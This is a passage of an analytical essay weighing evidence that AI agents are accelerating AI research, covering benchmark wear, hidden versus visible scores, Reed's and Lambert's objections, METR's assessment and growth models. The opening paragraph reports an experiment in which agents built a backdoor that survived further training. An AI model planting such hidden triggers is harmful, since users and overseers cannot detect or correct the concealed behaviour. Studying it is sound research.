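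In the most successful run, the agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, and make it survive later training. Early submissions already got top marks, so the score could no longer measure improvement. The agents then built harder tests for themselves and used them to develop a backdoor that further training on random data did not remove. When the team repeated the run, the agents did much the same. Two runs of one task are not enough to show that agents work better without a score. This task also had an advantage over the blog post, because the agents could check for themselves whether a backdoor had survived.

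## What the human record predicts for automated AI research

Karpathy's loop and Anthropic's teams of agents follow the routine that people have used for forty years, but under different conditions. The table compares human and automated research, and its last column gives a judgment on whether automation makes the human record a better or worse guide.

| | People | Research agents | Human record as a guide |
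|---|---|---|---|
| Scored attempts | Tens of thousands on a popular test | Hundreds per agent within days | Slightly worse |
| Variety among researchers | Many groups, though they copy each other | Copies of one or a few models | Worse for ideas, better for wear on the test |
| Information per attempt | A score, and people mostly react to records | From one bit up to the answers themselves | Good if agents see only scores, poor otherwise |
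| Hidden tests | Usual in contests, rare in papers | Cheap to add | Better, with Kaggle as the model |
| Who replaces a worn-out benchmark | People | Still people | Good for now |
| Contact with outside users | Slow but constant | None inside the loop | Worse |

The number of attempts matters least. An agent that runs 12 experiments an hour runs about 105,000 a year, and a thousand such agents would run about 100 million. With 10,000 test examples and models fixed in advance, the error bound is 3.3 percentage points for 100 million models, compared with 3.0 for a million. The error can exceed this bound when agents use earlier scores to choose what to try next, but so far the scores of agents that saw only scores have been close to their hidden results.

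Copies of one model will probably explore fewer ideas than the same number of research groups. Wen and colleagues' agents drifted towards the same few approaches unless someone assigned them different ones. But Mania and colleagues' work on ImageNet suggests that a test stays reliable through more reuse when the models evaluated on it are similar.

Replacing exhausted benchmarks may become the slowest step in the loop. METR updated its measurements of AI research skills in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task was to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. People therefore still have to write the tests, and models now exhaust them quickly.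 SuperGLUE lasted 20 months, while OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after less than five.

Human researchers also had a check that no leaderboard provided. A published change to the Transformer spread only if it kept working in other people's code. Agents inside one company don't get that check unless someone arranges it.

### Practice, data and the outside world

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks this lack of outside contact is decisive. He is arguing against a common view among AI companies and forecasters: once AI can do AI research, each generation will build a better successor, and systems far more capable than people in every field will soon follow, perhaps without leaving the data centre. Reed expects such an isolated system to get better at its tests and only appear to approach superintelligence. His argument has five steps:

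1. Models become good at what they practise.
2. AI companies lack the data that models would need to practise most kinds of work.
3. Learning more from each example wouldn't help, because for most work there are no suitable examples. The web has plenty of advice on negotiating but few records of the moves that negotiators made and how they turned out.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap. A system can't grade its own attempts at work it doesn't yet understand, and what customers want becomes known only when they choose.
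5. Models can therefore get the missing data only by working in the real economy.

Earlier cases partly support the first step. Practice on similar questions explained nearly all of newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K, and late gains on ImageNet did not improve results on satellite images. Reed adds that Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises for AI, describes an engineer spending a week on each exercise to fix a single observed failure. But the early ImageNet gains helped on almost every image task, including ones nobody had practised. The freelance index rose steeply across fields as different as architecture and animation, which suggests broad ability, but it is harder to interpret because outsiders don't know how many similar jobs Anthropic's models had practised on.

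To explain the second and third steps, Reed asks how well models would write code if the internet had never existed. He thinks models are in that position for most work. He gives the board game Dominion as a small example, since models have read a lot of strategy advice for it but haven't learned to play it well.

These two steps don't hold for AI research itself. An agent that trains a small model gets a true result from every run, so it produces its own practice data. Reed accepts an exception for coding, since AI companies are their own customers there. So his argument is compatible with very fast progress in AI research, and mainly concerns whether that progress would spread.

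For the fourth step, Reed cites the finding that maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench patches that pass. He calls the graders AI, but they were the projects' own tests. His point still holds, because an agent that saw only the test results could not have known which patches the maintainers would reject.

His claim about customers goes back to the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, who argued that no central planner could have the information that markets produce. Chatbot Arena fits this argument, because data from its users made a model better at what those users ask for. But the extra training barely helped with other tasks, which is a weakness in Reed's remedy. Votes, clicks and sales are also proxies, and METR's 2025 trial showed that even experienced programmers can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up.

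The leading companies are also far from isolated. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Companies growing this fast collect a lot of the data Reed has in mind. For them, his argument is about speed, because other fields would improve only as fast as customers adopt the models and share their data. Reed concludes that policymakers may be paying too much attention to AI companies' internal work, and that organisations with records of real work have more bargaining power than they realise.

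### One metric or many

In March 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert gave a different reason for doubt in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects. He agrees that models now help to build their successors, but argues that this can become an explosion only if the loop runs without outside help, each generation brings bigger improvements than the last, and the process loses no efficiency as it grows. He expects friction to prevent all three.

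The first source of friction is that agents optimise single metrics well, while a leading model needs many qualities at once. Lambert reckons that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things.

In Anthropic's experiments, agents improved several benchmarks at once, which counts against a strict version of this claim. However, instruction following got worse, and the agents' score didn't measure it. A commercial model has very many qualities that must not get worse, and nobody has written tests for all of them.

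Lambert's second point is that extra agents help less and less. He uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If agents can take over a share p of the work and do it N times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

With p at 90 percent, S cannot exceed 10, however large N becomes, because people still have to do the remaining tenth at their old speed. Lambert thinks a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, but that only some people benefit from 30 or 40 and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which is still in the range where Lambert expects large gains.

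The last friction is organisational, because people decide which projects get the computers. OpenAI likewise reports that people still set research priorities and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. This is the easiest friction to remove, since a company could hand the decision to its agents. However, Lambert doubts any company would let them spend billions of dollars unsupervised.

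He expected the trend to look more linear than exponential, but he also thought 2026 would feel like a huge step, so a single fast year is weak evidence against his forecast.

### What is easy to score

Another argument, older than either essay, is that developers improve the abilities they can score. Benchmark scores rise most, followed by performance on other tasks that are easy to score. Skills such as noticing which part of a messy problem matters improve only later, if at all. A forecaster who extrapolates benchmark scores will assume that these skills are improving just as fast. Working without supervision depends heavily on them, so an automated loop could lack the abilities it needs most.

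METR's November update offers some support for this, reporting that models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from its successful attempts. Newsroom America notes that this is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

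The freelance index suggests that such a lag can be short. Agents failed nearly every project when Mazeika and colleagues first measured that kind of work, but thirteen months later the best model passed about two in five. So this argument predicts a delay whose length depends on how long people take to find a good measure. A panel of judges was enough for freelance jobs, but judges of research directions might have to wait years to see which choice was right.

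### Twice as fast on well-specified tasks

The best evidence for the other side is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

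The main measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other reasonable analysis choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

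Combining many benchmarks also cancels fewer of their faults than it would if the benchmarks were independent. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* argues that most benchmarks are similar, so 20 of them showing the same trend might provide only about as much evidence as three independent observations.

METR had other evidence, but the published report leaves out most of what METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. Nobody outside can check the reasoning, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. That trust seems reasonable, since METR took no payment for the work and was free to publish its main conclusions.

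METR estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that AI assistance causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that companies also use computers to test ideas before the main training run. If AI gave Anthropic's researchers more ideas to test, the company had good reason to buy more computing power for testing them. He uses a formula in which

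software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes both people and AI. Quadrupling labour alone makes progress 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both labour and compute makes it 4 times as fast. Tadepalli counts the extra computers separately and attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. The two estimates partly measure different things. If Anthropic bought the computers because AI had made them more useful, AI was still a cause of the whole acceleration, but a limit on research compute would hold back much of it.

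OpenAI's figures come from everyday work instead of benchmarks. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Results varied by task. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at writing code for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users.

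A task's difficulty still matters even when success is easy to check. Inference code has clear measures, such as speed and correct output, yet the agents usually failed at it.

Success rates like these may also be too high. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which are probably the less well-specified ones. People also stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

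"Well-specified" means that somebody has already decided what to do and how to recognise success. This excludes choosing the problem, noticing that a test has stopped measuring what it should, and deciding whether a result matters. People chose both the alignment failures that Anthropic's agents worked on and the benchmarks. A company could double its speed on well-specified work and gain much less overall if its researchers then spent most of their time deciding what to specify next.

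### Could better AI research be enough?

Those who expect an explosion reply to sceptics that an automated loop needs to become good at AI research, not to learn medicine or management directly. Much of that research skill is fairly easy to measure, since a better training method gives a lower error for the same amount of computation, and agents can practise it as much as their computing power allows. If they discover methods that learn from far fewer examples, their successors could pick up other skills quickly once they reach the outside world.

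There is good precedent for a narrow test selecting a general learning method. Translation benchmarks favoured the Transformer, and the designs that did best on ImageNet also did best on ImageNot.

But the same loop promoted many methods that were not general, including most later changes to the Transformer. Researchers found out which methods were general by trying them on other problems.

Reed similarly argues that agents could not tell which of two learning methods was better without a varied set of problems. That seems right, but variety does not require a whole economy. Existing datasets were enough to show that the Transformer was unusual. It would be much harder to use them to judge a method for learning on the job, over months and from unreliable feedback. Lambert adds that people do not always find a model with lower error more useful.

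### From a faster loop to an explosion

Even a loop that makes real progress may not accelerate explosively. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, works out what METR's result would imply. Capability depends on both computing power and software, so if computing power grows at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast (Cotra estimates 2 to 3 times) to double the overall rate of progress.

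Better software depends on computers for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have become 4 to 9 times as effective. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for that, she estimates roughly 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

By Amdahl's law, researchers could work 10 times as fast only if AI took over at least 90 percent of their work, even if it did that part instantly. That is hard to reconcile with agents that complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks, although that figure comes from another company and people can redirect their time to whatever AI does well. Staff estimates are also weak evidence for such a speedup, because the programmers in METR's study judged their own speed so badly.

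Tadepalli's argument would ease the tension. By his formula, tripling software progress through labour alone takes 7.4 times as much labour. If research compute also triples, three times as much labour is enough, and AI needs to take over only about two-thirds of the work. Growth in research compute is therefore one of the most useful numbers Anthropic could publish.

Whether the acceleration would feed on itself depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. A standard model from economics, associated with Charles Jones, writes the growth rate of software efficiency A as

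growth rate of A = constant × F^λ × A^(−β)

F is research effort, which combines labour and compute. The exponent λ is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is higher when each improvement makes the next one harder. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, λ/β equals that rate divided by the growth rate of effort.

Suppose AI does all the research labour, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A, and research compute stays fixed. With Tadepalli's exponents, effort grows as A^0.55, so progress speeds up by itself only if 0.55 × λ/β is greater than 1.

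Recent figures give a rough estimate of this number. If efficiency doubles every 8 months, compute triples each year and staff doubles each year, the logarithmic growth rates are 1.04 for efficiency and 0.88 for effort. λ/β is then about 1.19, and the test number is 0.65. At that value AI would still speed up research, but each round would add less than the one before. Plausible doubling times of 5 to 14 months give test numbers from 1.04 down to 0.37, so an explosion is possible only at the fast end.

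The result is fragile. Efficiency estimates based on benchmarks count some practice for the tests as progress, which makes the result too high. The calculation also leaves out academic researchers, whose work companies use. Their numbers have probably grown more slowly than those of company researchers, so including them would raise the result. The model also treats better AI as equivalent to more researchers of the same quality, but a smarter researcher may find ideas that no number of ordinary ones would.

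Experiments could settle more of this than further arguments about old data. A company could measure how much compute limits progress by randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams and comparing what they discover. Training old and new designs on both old and new data would show how much "algorithmic" progress came from the data. If most of it did, agents that only rewrite code would find less to improve. Researchers could also test whether improvements found in small training runs hold in much larger ones. Karpathy tested whether improvements found in a 12-layer model held in a 24-layer one, but a test at the scale of the leading models would cost as much as building one, so only a few companies could run it.

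### Observations that would separate the views

The most direct way to test the two views is to track the gap between visible and hidden scores over time. The gap should widen as agents take over more of the research if the sceptics are right, whereas both scores should rise together if the optimists are. The average gap of 3.3 points for autoresearch on *FML-bench* comes from one measurement with one language model, so researchers would need to repeat it with each new generation of models. The hidden test would also have to come from a different source than the visible one to reveal shortcuts.

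Reed's view predicts that models will improve at the skills for which there is training data. After AI research speeds up sharply, coding ability should improve faster, while ability in fields where companies have few customers should improve at the same rate as before. The opposite view predicts that models will soon improve even at work that no developer prepared them for. Private projects like those in the freelance index could test this, provided that developers disclose how much similar work they trained their models on.

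If Lambert is right, each doubling of the number of agents should add less, and the acceleration should level off. If the acceleration compounds, as Cotra thinks it could, Anthropic's index should rise faster in 2027 than in 2026. A steady rate of twice the old one would be harder to interpret, because the acceleration would have stopped growing, but AI's contribution would have to keep increasing to hold that rate as ideas get harder to find. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is so wide that only a large change would be visible within a year.

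Revenue is a useful check because it depends on customers instead of test scores, but the combined total can be misleading. Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue had been multiplying by 3 to 4 each year and Anthropic's by 10. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, combined growth speeds up even if neither company's growth rate changes, so each company's own rate is the better measure.

The evaluations that models design for METR are also worth following. If METR's staff begin to find some of them useful, agents could start replacing worn-out benchmarks, which people have done in every earlier case.
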